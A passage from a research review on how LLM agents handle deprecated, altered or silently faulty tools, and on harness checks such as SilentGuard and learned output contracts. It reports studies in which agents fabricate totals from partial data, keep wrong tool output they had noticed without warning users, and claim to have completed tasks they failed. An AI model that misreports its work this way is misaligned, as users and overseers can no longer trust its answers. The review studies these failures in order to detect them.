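The team also examined 50 failures from each of several models on the unseen alterations. The statically trained Llama3-8B kept calling deprecated tools in 78% of its failures, compared with 2% for ToolEVO. The share was 6% for GPT-4o-mini and a larger Llama model without this fine-tuning, so static training probably caused much of the continued use of deprecated tools. ToolEVO's remaining failures were mostly planning errors, such as repeatedly calling a tool after missing the answer in its response.

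### Which parts of ToolEVO matter

Removing `UpdateTool` lowered Llama3-8B's score on the unseen alterations from 61.6% to 55.4% on easy questions and from 28.3% to 21.9% on hard ones. Removing reflection on rejected calls lowered the scores more, to 41.7% and 15.5%, even though the model could still reflect on deprecation messages. Correcting a malformed call to a new tool was apparently harder than discovering that the tool existed.

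In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues changed one aspect of the tools at a time. Changing parameters lowered accuracy more than changing tool names, and the drop was larger on hard questions. They suggest that a model may overlook a small change to a parameter when the tool's name stays the same.

Changes to response formats had little effect, but the changes tested were very mild. The altered tools wrapped the original text in an object with two fields, `State` and `Message`, without removing any information. ToolQA-D therefore provides little evidence about the effects of removed fields or changed types, which are common in real APIs.

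### How much help the errors in ToolQA-D gave

ToolQA-D's deprecation errors name the replacement tool, so a model can do well by copying that name from the message. Real servers rarely provide the name, and Yasmin and colleagues found that few web APIs even mention a deprecation in the response.

The prompt also included a hint that tools might be deprecated, since it instructed every model to call `UpdateTool` after discovering that a tool was deprecated and successfully using the new one. This seems inconsistent with the team's statement that the prompts did not indicate that tools might become deprecated.

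The unseen alterations also resemble those used in training. Both sets split a filtering tool's single condition into several numbered ones, require a fixed phrase before any Python code, and rename `DBName` to `DatabaseName`. The results are good evidence that ToolEVO's training transfers to new names, but weaker evidence that it transfers to new kinds of restructuring.

### ToolMaster's trial calls

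ToolEVO's models learn about a change when a call fails. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, trained models to probe tools before relying on them. Their method, ToolMaster, has three steps:

1. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, tries out the tools with sample inputs, then solves the task and corrects its errors along the way. A filter keeps only successful trajectories that follow these instructions.
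2. The team fine-tunes a smaller model on trajectories for 1,500 requests.
3. The smaller model practises on another 800 requests with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It attempts each request four times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. An attempt earns one point for the correct format and one for an answer that a judge model accepts.

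The model gets no reward for trial calls themselves, so reinforcement learning should preserve them only where they help the model reach the right answer.

The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4o, acting as judge, considered solved on StableToolBench.

| Model | Untrained | Best other training method | ToolMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.4% | 58.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.6% | 59.3% | 66.3% |
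| Qwen3-14B | 54.7% | 61.2% | 71.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training in general rather than from trial calls. Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.5% when the researchers trained it in both stages on ordinary solutions without trials, so the trial-and-execution format accounts for about 5 points of the 23-point improvement.

ToolMaster's advantage was clearer on tools outside the training data. On a collection of film tools, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69% untrained and 86% with ToolMaster. After training with four other methods, it scored 56–68%, below the untrained model. On ToolHop, which requires chains of calls, ToolMaster raised the score from 16.7% to 37.4%. The improvement over training without trials was larger on questions that needed at least one tool unlike those in the training data.

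These tests used unfamiliar tools, not tools that behave differently from their documentation. A habit of probing should help with outdated documentation too, but Gao and colleagues did not measure that. Trial calls add delay, and the team warns that they can be unsafe with tools that modify data.

### The fragility of static training

In a study presented at ICML in July, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how static training affects a model. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 tasks with 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices. One used supervised fine-tuning on correct trajectories, and the other used reinforcement learning with GRPO. With unchanged tools, the fine-tuned model reached 82.3% accuracy and the reinforcement-learning model 91.4%.

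The researchers then altered the tools. Each figure below, except those in the last row, is an average over three experiments, each with a different tool altered.

| Change | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Small addition to the tool's name | 76.7% | 90.6% |
| Random name, such as `Tool_a2fb` | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Old name given to a useless tool, new name to the right one | 49.8% | 68.7% |
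| Error that names the replacement tool | 57.3% | 89.1% |
| Error that names no replacement | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Empty response | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Reversed order of dependent calls | 39.7% | 43.6% |

In the three tests with altered names, the prompt contained the correct new documentation, so the models only had to read it. The model trained with supervised fine-tuning relied much more on the old names than the one trained with reinforcement learning. When `get_adult_cost_by_name` became `get_1_adult_cost_by_name`, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 66.9%, while the reinforcement-learning model still scored 90.9%.

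The two rows with error messages are directly relevant to ToolEVO's result. A usable alternative existed in both tests, but when the error message named it, the reinforcement-learning model scored 21 points higher and the fine-tuned model only 2 points higher. Even a model that follows feedback well may therefore do much worse when a server reports a failure without naming a replacement.

In one transcript, a distance tool returned the message that it now "Requires mode=3". The fine-tuned model mentioned the new mode but misinterpreted it as a change in the roles of the two places, and looked up a phone number. The model trained with reinforcement learning repeated the call with the right mode.

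Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. Fine-tuning used clean demonstrations, in which the response always confirmed that the preceding call had worked. In reinforcement learning, the model saw its own calls fail and lost reward if it ignored the failures. However, neither method prepared the model for reversed dependencies, such as having to find a phone number before the coordinates instead of after. Both models tended to assume the old order even though the documentation described the new one.

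The study covers one small model and one set of tools, but the trends were similar when the team replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance API and retrained both versions.

The researchers then repaired the fine-tuning data instead of switching to reinforcement learning. They altered 30% of the trajectories by adding renamed tools, messages that redirect the model, and fatal errors after which it should stop. In the test where an old name belonged to a useless tool, the accuracy loss fell from 50.4% to 4.1%. The model also declined 99.6% of impossible tasks, up from 0.2%. Results after redirection messages also improved greatly, but the new training data contained messages of that kind.

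ToolEVO also relies on supervised fine-tuning and copes with changed tools, so including failures and recoveries in the training data may matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Training on randomised perturbations

Zhou and colleagues, who built AgentRobustBench, borrowed domain randomisation from robotics, where engineers train a robot in many varied simulations so that the real world resembles one more variation. They applied the technique to tools by training Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 3,984 altered tasks. The 16 kinds of alteration included typing errors in requests, reworded descriptions, duplicate tool names and misleading information about a tool's cost or speed.

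The training data contained no failed calls, so the benchmark's runtime errors tested whether the training transferred to a problem it did not cover. The following results are the accuracy without alterations minus the reported losses.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy without alterations | Accuracy after an error |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on unaltered tasks | 59.8% | 2.1% |
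| Reinforcement learning on unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on altered tasks | 64.3% | 41.2% |

Randomised training closed 27% of the gap that remained after ordinary reinforcement learning. But ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model worse at recovering, so about half of the nine-point improvement only restored the ability the model had lost.

The model became more persistent but no better at diagnosing errors. Failures after an error fell from 808 to 702. Among these, cases where the model made no further call fell from 380 to 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to 462. Persistence helped because the benchmark's errors were all temporary. A model that has learned only to retry would keep sending `user_id` to a server that now requires `customer_id`.

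Training on other kinds of alteration also transferred only partly. Training on typing errors, rewording and duplicate tools raised accuracy on misleading tool information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size included misleading information.

### Whether stronger models need this training

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on ToolQA-D suggest that a capable general model can adapt without special training. On easy questions, it lost only five points on the unseen alterations and nearly matched ToolEVO. On hard questions, it stayed ahead of both ToolEVO models, but its own score fell by 13 points. ToolMaster also helped the newer Qwen3-8B less than Qwen2.5-7B, adding three points rather than 17 on the film tools and six rather than 21 on ToolHop.

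Other results give less reason to expect capability alone to solve the problem. In AgentRobustBench, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 43.3% after an error, barely more than the 3-billion-parameter model with randomised training. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The 32-billion-parameter version of one tool-trained model lost 40 points after errors, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 30. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested eleven models with up to 32 versions of a schema and found that performance depended strongly on the version. It recommends testing trained models on interfaces other than the one used in their training.

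None of the four training studies tested the strongest models of 2026. Elsewhere, GPT-6 Astra excelled at ARC-AGI-3's games but rarely recovered from misleading credential errors in Xu and Wu's experiment. A more direct test would give current models outdated documentation and error messages that do not name the replacement. Researchers could build such tests with tools like ProEvolve, which *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) describes as a way to change an environment's data, tools and schemas programmatically.

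This training makes the most sense for a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own tools, since it can add failures and renamed tools to data it has to prepare anyway. People who cannot retrain their model need another remedy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues added a small repair step between the model and its tools, which fixed failures caused by renamed fields, outdated examples and distracting extra tools. In their main model, a validator that checks calls for formal errors could detect all but 2 of 67 such failures, but only because these changes left the tools' meaning intact.

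## How often agents notice a silent change

A validator like Chattopadhyay and colleagues' cannot detect when a tool returns a wrong value in the right format or starts to interpret an argument differently, so the agent has to notice the problem itself.

### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five language models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a wrong result presented as a calculator's output. The researchers had changed a digit of the correct result, shifted its magnitude or reversed its sign. GPT-3.5 solved up to 85% of the problems on its own, but only 23% with a wrong result in its prompt. GPT-4 fell from 90% to 76%. The models often copied the wrong number and invented a justification for it.

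A short warning that the tool could be wrong made most models more sceptical. It raised GPT-3.5's score from 46% to 81% when the model also reasoned step by step. Models rejected a wrong result more often when its digits looked very different from the correct ones. The numerical size of the error mattered less. Models missed far more errors in answers above a million.

The models did better when they only had to accept or reject a result. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong results, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and GPT-3.5 79%. The larger models caught most errors in problems they could not solve. But when warned, the smaller models also rejected many correct results.

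### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan tested agents in the middle of long tasks, when they have more to attend to than a single sum. The test used 24 BFCL tasks, each with several user requests. The six models were the reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

In each trial with a fault, the software interfered with one call and then let the tools work normally. To corrupt a result, it changed a number by 20–60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Of the 1,920 trials, 384 had no fault. Kraishan excluded another 226 in which the agent never made a call that would trigger the fault.

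A separate model read the call, the result and the agent's next message, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told which trials contained faults, and its judgments matched a human coder's in 86% of cases.

| Result of the call | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 306 | 26.8% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
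| Error: tool missing | 273 | 91.2% |
| Error: parameter renamed | 284 | 91.2% |

Agents noticed the three kinds of error almost equally often, although each kind requires a different response. The detection rate for wrong values is less certain (95% interval 46% to 71%) because it varied a lot between tasks.

Corrupted results hardly affected whether the agent left the environment in the right state. Agents reached the same state as in a fault-free run in 60.4% of these trials, almost as often as two fault-free runs agreed. But this measure excludes what the agent told the user, so it doesn't count errors such as reporting a wrong account balance without changing anything.

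### Why the no-fault baseline matters

Agents treated 58.8% of wrong values as problems, but they also treated 26.8% of correct results as problems. The difference is 32 percentage points, compared with 64.5 for explicit errors. The detection rate alone is not enough because an agent that questioned every result would notice every corrupted one without being able to tell it from a correct one.

If agents would have questioned 26.8% of the results anyway, wrong values made them suspicious in only 44% of the remaining cases (32/73.2), compared with 88% for error messages.

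False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 results were wrong, agents at Kraishan's rates would question about 6 of the wrong results and 265 of the correct ones. Only about 1 in 45 doubts would be justified, so an operator could not simply stop the agent whenever it expressed one.

### Recovery in ToolMaze

ToolMaze, the benchmark in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), has 400 tasks with 270 simulated tools. It varies both whether a fault produces an error and how long the fault lasts. A transient fault affects only the first call, so a retry works. A permanent fault continues, so the agent has to find another route, or stop if there is none.

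An explicit fault returns an error, while an implicit one returns bad data in the right format. The bad data was meant to be obvious to anyone with common sense. Examples include a negative price, the weather in Tokyo when the agent asked about Beijing, and a confirmed booking without a confirmation number.

The table shows how often agents recovered from a fault they encountered, averaged over nine models. Their prompt included a warning about faulty tools.

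| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Bad data without an error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

An agent can notice a fault and still not recover from it. In one example that Zhu and colleagues describe, an agent recognised the corrupted data but passed it to the next tool anyway. The left column is still a good indication of how often agents notice, because the same retry fixes both kinds of transient fault. Agents clearly knew how to retry, so most of the 54-point gap probably comes from failing to see the problem or to take it seriously.

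Among six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 17.9-point increase in success on fault-free tasks, but only a 4.9-point increase in recovery from faults.

### Answers built on partial data

Some wrong results are accurate but incomplete. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files and databases. Across 2,100 runs with faults, agents answered correctly in 45.6%, reported that they could not complete the task in 37.1%, and gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3%.

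Partial data caused the most wrong answers, 38.3%. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call all such answers fabrications, although this agent correctly added the rows it received and failed to notice that some were missing.

When a tool denied permission, agents gave wrong answers in only 15.3% of runs and usually reported the failure. To test whether the returned content caused this difference, the researchers varied only that content and kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same.

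| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Failure reported or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents rarely investigated incomplete or malformed data. They repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs.

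### The monitor's weakness on partial data

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor to catch what the agents missed. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can suggest a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor also makes up to four checks:

- Ordinary code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs.
- If the answer contains no value that the code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
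- For sums, averages and counts, the code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent received.
- A language model checks whether the agent answered a different question.

The agent can revise an answer that the monitor rejects. In an early version, the monitor simply asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. Of 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones.

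The final version of the monitor raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and reduced fabricated ones from 17.3% to 10.8%. On partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor took no action in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs because it normally acts only after an error. Its calculations could not detect the missing data either, because a total computed from half the rows is correct for the rows the agent received.

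### Whether reasoning and warnings help

The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In Kraishan's experiment, reasoning models treated faults as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, and the difference was clearest in Qwen3. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often but recovered about equally often. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their four agents, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% on partial data.

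Kraishan compared separate versions of a model and judged them by what they wrote after the result, so a reasoning model that had doubts but did not mention them counted as not noticing. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, instead altered web search results, document summaries and the output of a code executor, and measured how often agents used the wrong information in their final answers. Two Qwen3 models accepted plausible errors from all three tools less often when they reasoned first, so Kraishan's finding may partly reflect doubts that the models did not write down.

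Instructions also had very different effects.

| Study | Added instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | GPT-3.5's correct answers with step-by-step reasoning: 46% to 81% |
| Kraishan | Briefly check each result against expectations | Wrong values noticed by two Claude models: 60.6% to 59.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may return unexpected data, so check that it makes sense | Recovery from transient bad data: 5% to 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
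| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never invent values | Fabrication on partial data: 38% to 40% |
| Yang and colleagues | Use more tool calls to verify conflicting results | Wrong code output accepted by six models: 40% to 30% |

The largest gains came from warnings that a tool could return bad data. An instruction not to invent values doesn't help an agent that thinks its data is complete. ToolMaze may overstate the benefit of a warning, because both of its prompts included a rule against replacing a tool's result with the agent's own knowledge. That rule may have discouraged agents from questioning bad data when they had no warning.

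### Why agents accept wrong results

Kraishan suggests that agents respond to the error channel (the part of a response that reports a failure) rather than to the content. This would explain why three very different errors were almost equally easy to notice. But agents might also accept wrong values because the deviations are too small to notice, or because they cannot check the values.

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, agents accepted small errors more often than large ones. They accepted 68.0% of plausible but wrong search answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and 12.6% of unrelated answers, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. They accepted 35.5% of code executor results that were off by up to 100%, and 24.5% of those with larger errors. Small deviations therefore explain only some of the failures, since agents still accepted about a quarter of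 the larger code executor errors, and ToolMaze's bad data was also meant to be obvious.

Models often accept wrong tool output even when they could have answered correctly on their own. Yang and colleagues looked separately at questions that a model could usually answer correctly without the tool. Wrong output still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of these cases for web search and 33.5% for the code executor. In a smaller search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates were 33–40%.

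Agents could not always confirm their suspicions. The software altered every number the code executor printed, so rerunning the code did not give the right answer. Nearly every model made more calls when the output was wrong, which suggests that many had noticed a problem.

Some agents evidently notice an error and accept the tool's output anyway. In the runs in which two Qwen3 models accepted wrong code output, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and the correct value 64–73% of the time. Across all the models tested, only 4.2% of final answers based on wrong search results or code output included a warning to the user.

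Whether a model accepts a wrong result can depend on who or what supplied it. Six models accepted 40.2% of the wrong results from the code executor, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The source made little difference for search results. Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the agent had access to the tool.

Kraishan's explanation is therefore only partly right. Agents do read the content, since they reject many absurd values and, in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, an empty result misled them only slightly more often than an explicit refusal. But without an error message, they trust plausible results too much, especially from a tool they expect to be reliable. People may have to catch the failures that agents miss. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) cites a production system in which people reading the output were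 the first to discover 70% of silent failures.

### One-off errors and lasting changes of meaning

Most of these experiments corrupt data rather than make a lasting change to how a tool works. Kraishan altered a single result, as did *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of agents solving mathematics problems. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, altered one value in a workflow. An agent that doubts a single corrupted result can often call the tool again and get the right one.

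ToolMaze's permanent faults and the altered code output last longer, but the data is still wrong in both cases. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) studies another lasting change, in which a tool's underlying records change between tasks. The tools still work as documented, so an agent that looks up the record again gets the current answer.

When a tool changes what a value means, every response can still be correct under the new rules. Suppose a task list used to treat priority 1 as the highest and now treats 4 as the highest. An agent that marks an urgent task with a 1 gives it the lowest priority. Repeating the call produces the same response and may make the agent more confident in its mistake.

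Xu, Yin and colleagues tested changes of this kind in *Experience Rot* (2026), using six models and small calendar, task and mail services. An agent first succeeded at a task with one version of a service, then received a similar task. In some runs the service had changed in between, for example by reversing the priority scale or counting weekdays from Sunday instead of Monday. The changed service still accepted outdated calls and returned the same response as it did for correct ones.

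When the documentation did not explain what the numbers meant, agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without earlier experience and in 100% with experience of the current version. With experience of the other version, they succeeded in 23%, and every first attempt to write data used the outdated meaning.

Even with complete documentation, agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49% of tasks, while agents without experience succeeded in 88–100%, depending on the change. Some agents with outdated experience used an old field name when the tool definition in their prompt listed the new one. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent reported completing the task.

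The response to an outdated call contained no sign of the error, so these agents missed it because they did not check further. The services had tools that displayed the stored data in plain words, such as "Highest" or "Tuesday". Agents that made an outdated call and then read the stored data corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs.

Agents paid less attention to information they had not asked for. In another test, the services returned the stored data after every write, which raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received data showing its mistake but did not correct it.

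These tests used small, invented services, and when the documentation omitted the old meaning, the earlier request stated it. All the changes were to values that the agent sends. A changed meaning in a response may be harder to notice. For example, if the invented shop starts to mark unpaid orders as "confirmed", reading the order again returns the same word.

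## Checks that catch silent changes

An agent that rereads the shop's order has nothing to compare the word "confirmed" with. The software around the agent can supply a comparison.

Suppose a tool called `search_reports` counts the reports on a topic and accepts a date filter. Its database holds 900 reports on floods, 340 from before 2020 and 560 from 2020 or later. Then the server starts ignoring the date filter. An agent that asks for reports from before 2020 now gets 900 instead of 340, with a success code and no warning. Four kinds of check could expose the change.

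| What the check compares | Check on the date filter | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The response with the request | Do the counts before and after 2020 add up to the total? | Extra queries to the same tool |
| The result with an independent source | Does another database give a similar count? | A second source with similar coverage |
| New behaviour with recorded behaviour | Does a stored query still return 340? | A trusted record and stable data |
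| A repaired program with its old output | Does the rewritten program still print what the old one printed? | The old output for the same input |

### Invariants

An invariant is a property that every correct response must have. If `search_reports` returned the reports themselves, a program could check that each one dates from before 2020. If the tool returns only a count, the program has to send further queries. Dip and colleagues use the identity

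N(F) + N(F′ and not C) = N(F′)

where N is the count the tool returns, F is the full request, C is one of its conditions and F′ is the request without C. Here C is "before 2020". While the filter works, 340 + 560 = 900. Once the server ignores it, both queries with a date return 900, and the sum is 1,800.

A program can check a tool's results without knowing the right answer by using a rule that software testers call a metamorphic relation. The rule connects the result of one call with the result of a changed follow-up call, and the program checks whether the two are consistent, as *Multi-Agent LLM-based Metamorphic Testing for REST APIs* (2026) explains.

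Li tests a simpler relation, that removing a working filter should change the result. On a commercial people-search service, filtering by company size "51-200" returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no size filter. The service expected "51,200", which returned 28,417.

A working filter can also leave the count unchanged, since every flood report might date from before 2020. When Li tested 19 free-text parameters, nine seemed to have no effect, but only two of these results were conclusive. Those two came from sets of more than 246 million records, while the other seven came from sets of 2 to 50. The identity avoids this problem because a working filter would still satisfy it, with 900 + 0 = 900. But it needs one more query and a tool that can express the opposite condition.

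### How SilentGuard enforces them

In November 2026, Dip and colleagues published SilentGuard, a set of checks in the software that runs the agent's tool calls (the harness). Some of its invariants, like the identity, follow from what a filter means. Others come from the API's published list of parameters, and the rest are patterns that a program learns from clean responses, such as a price always being positive.

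1. The harness rejects a call that uses a parameter missing from the published list.
2. After every other call, it runs the checks that suit the tool. For a count, it tests the identity for each condition in turn.
3. If a result passes, the agent receives it unchanged. If it fails, the harness repeats the call once and passes on the new result only if that one passes.
4. After a second failure, the harness withholds the result if the failed check is exact. If the check is a learned pattern, it adds a warning and leaves the result visible.
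5. The harness accepts a count as the agent's final answer only if the count passed. After two rejected answers, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

Learned patterns lead only to warnings because they can be wrong. SilentGuard estimates a pattern's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples that fit it. Withholding requires a rate of at most 1%, which takes at least 98 examples, and no learned pattern in the experiments had more than 52.

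### Silent faults in real APIs

Dip and colleagues sent plausible but faulty requests to 15 public research APIs, and 11 of them returned at least one wrong result without an error. The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, which ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of 2,921,148 instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number.

Ten of the APIs ignored misnamed filters, which was the most common problem. Six of the 14 APIs that the team could test for page limits returned fewer records than requested without reporting it. Three ignored a filter if its value contained a typing error, such as a bad date.

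In a value swap, the harness changes a filter's value and expects a different count. This check caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. For the mistyped values, the identity check or the value swap caught all 15 faulty queries, and neither flagged any of the 15 correct ones. The survey shows how the APIs handled faulty requests at one time, so it does not measure how often the APIs change.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

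To measure the effect on agents, the team built a catalog of 400 invented records. In each of 36 tasks, the agent had to count the records that met two or three conditions. The server applied one of six faults on every call, such as dropping the last condition or replacing "and" with "or". The table gives averages for seven open models.

| Safeguard | Wrong count | Correct count | No count given | Correct when nothing was faulty |
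|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warning after a failed check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| The same warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone changed little, although many agents mentioned it in their answers. Adding a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. Without the warning, the same prompt left 73.3% of answers wrong, so the agents needed both evidence of the fault and a way to decline.

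Even with the warning and permission, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, Sol gave a wrong count in 2.3% of faulty runs, Terra in 35.9% and Luna in 45.1%. SilentGuard kept all three at or below 1.4% because it withholds the number instead of relying on the model to reject it.

The harness also needs evidence from the extra queries. When another model judged the results without seeing those queries, agents still gave wrong counts in 70.8% of runs, even though the harness blocked whatever the judge rejected. With the extra queries, the figure fell to 6.1%.

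SilentGuard almost never recovered the right count, and it withheld some correct counts when the server ignored "not", one of the six faults. Agents without a safeguard gave a wrong count in only 6.2% of these runs, but the fault broke the identity's second query, which led SilentGuard to withhold the correct counts too.

How many answers an agent gives up by abstaining depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of the tasks were faulty, SilentGuard would answer 67% of all tasks, with 3.3% of its answers wrong, while an unguarded agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. SilentGuard also roughly doubled the time for a faulty run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds, and nearly tripled the tokens, although it makes no extra model calls itself.

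### A real date filter

The catalog's faults were artificial, but another experiment closely matches the `search_reports` example. iNaturalist, a database of wildlife observations, silently ignores dates in dd/mm/yyyy format. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation that recommended this format.

Without a safeguard, 97.1% of the answers were wrong. Checking the parameter's name could not help, because the name was valid. SilentGuard's value swap cut wrong answers to 20.0%, but agents gave the right count in only 2.9% of runs and no count in the other 77.1%. With correct documentation and no safeguard, agents answered correctly 88.6% of the time.

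Four of the seven wrong answers passed because the live total changed slightly between the request and the check, so the ignored filter seemed to have an effect. A check can allow for such small changes, as Li's does. One of Li's queries returned 3,216,043 records and, two calls later, 3,216,042.

The results were much better when the documentation gave a wrong filter name. Across nine real APIs, SilentGuard lowered wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Checking the name against the published list did just as well on its own. That check reports an error that would otherwise go unnoticed and returns the allowed names, so the agent can correct its call.

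### Warnings that list other tools

*Outcome Monitors*, published in August 2026, describes a system that never withholds a result. It learns rules called "contracts" from clean responses. For example, it accepts "this number is positive" as a contract if the number appears in at least three examples and is positive in all of them. Other contracts cover a field's type, its usual categories, the order of two dates, or a value that should match one in the request.

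If a response breaks a contract, the agent still receives it, with a short notice. In one case, the notice reported that a weather tool had returned a temperature as text where earlier responses had whole numbers. It then listed the original tool and another weather service as ways to get the temperature. The agent could use either or ignore the notice.

The researchers tested the monitor on 80 tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, all with bad data and no error message.

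| Model | Tasks completed without the monitor | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 14 of 80 | 27 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 3 of 80 | 15 of 80 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 5 of 80 | 25 of 80 |
| MiniMax M3 | 5 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Across the DeepSeek and Qwen models, completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1%, and the list of tools seems to account for the gain. In a separate test, the software added a general warning to every result. The warning alone made little difference, but adding the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. A specific description of the problem worked no better than "This result may be unreliable", though the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

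The contracts caught 79.6% of ToolMaze's silent faults and raised false alarms on 1.4% of clean responses. They caught only about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, they caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values, 6 of 27 in plausible text, and none of the 8 truncated outputs.

A bare count of 900 from `search_reports` would break none of these contracts, since it is a positive whole number. Dip and colleagues found the same problem in their catalog, where only 3.5% of faulty runs broke contracts of this kind and 72.2% of answers from agents with the monitor were still wrong. Learned contracts are suited to catching results that look abnormal, but detecting an ignored filter requires extra queries.

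### A second source

An agent can also compare a result with an independent source. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a share price of $150 when another finance service lists $148.50. The comparison adds 200–500 milliseconds, so the paper reserves it and similar checks for cases where the software has no record of the agent's tool calls.

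Repeating the original call is a weaker test than checking the result by another method. If a server ignores a date filter and returns 900, repeating the call would return 900 again, but a second database might return about 340. *When Tools Lie* also distinguishes recomputation from a cross-check by another method. In one of its examples, a tool returned only the solution 8 for a quadratic equation. The agent factored the equation itself, found the missing solution 3, and confirmed both by substitution.

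There is little evidence of how much a second source helps in practice. In one test in *Outcome Monitors*, the software automatically called a substitute tool after certain results. It made only 19 such calls, and agents completed 30 of 114 tasks instead of 27, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

An improvement after a second look is also hard to interpret, because another attempt alone may have helped the agent. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) therefore compares a second attempt in which the agent starts afresh with one in which it receives its first answer and an instruction to check it against the source data.

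### Recorded behaviour and repaired programs

The third kind of check needs a record from before the change. ProbeID, by Chen and colleagues, compares a tool's new responses with those it recorded when someone approved the tool. For `search_reports`, the record might contain the count of 340. A query about a closed period works better than one about the current year, whose count would change every week.

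A related check applies when someone rewrites a program to cope with a changed tool. *Accepted but Wrong*, a November 2026 study by a different team, Chen and colleagues, examined 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database SQLite. The team built 73 tasks, including seven controls that none of the changes affected. In the main experiment, a repair meant choosing among ready-made code fragments, so the team could run every possible repair. A repair counted as wrong if it failed on hidden inputs.

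On the 52 affected test tasks, a check that ran each repaired program on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one edge input, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, reduced this to 6.5%, and the check still blocked only 1.0% of correct repairs. The expected output for the added input came from running the old program on the old version, so the check did not rely on a model's judgment of the right answer.

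The choice of input matters, as the date filter shows. If a typical request asks for reports up to today, the count is 900 with or without the filter. If the request has a cut-off in 2020, the two counts differ.

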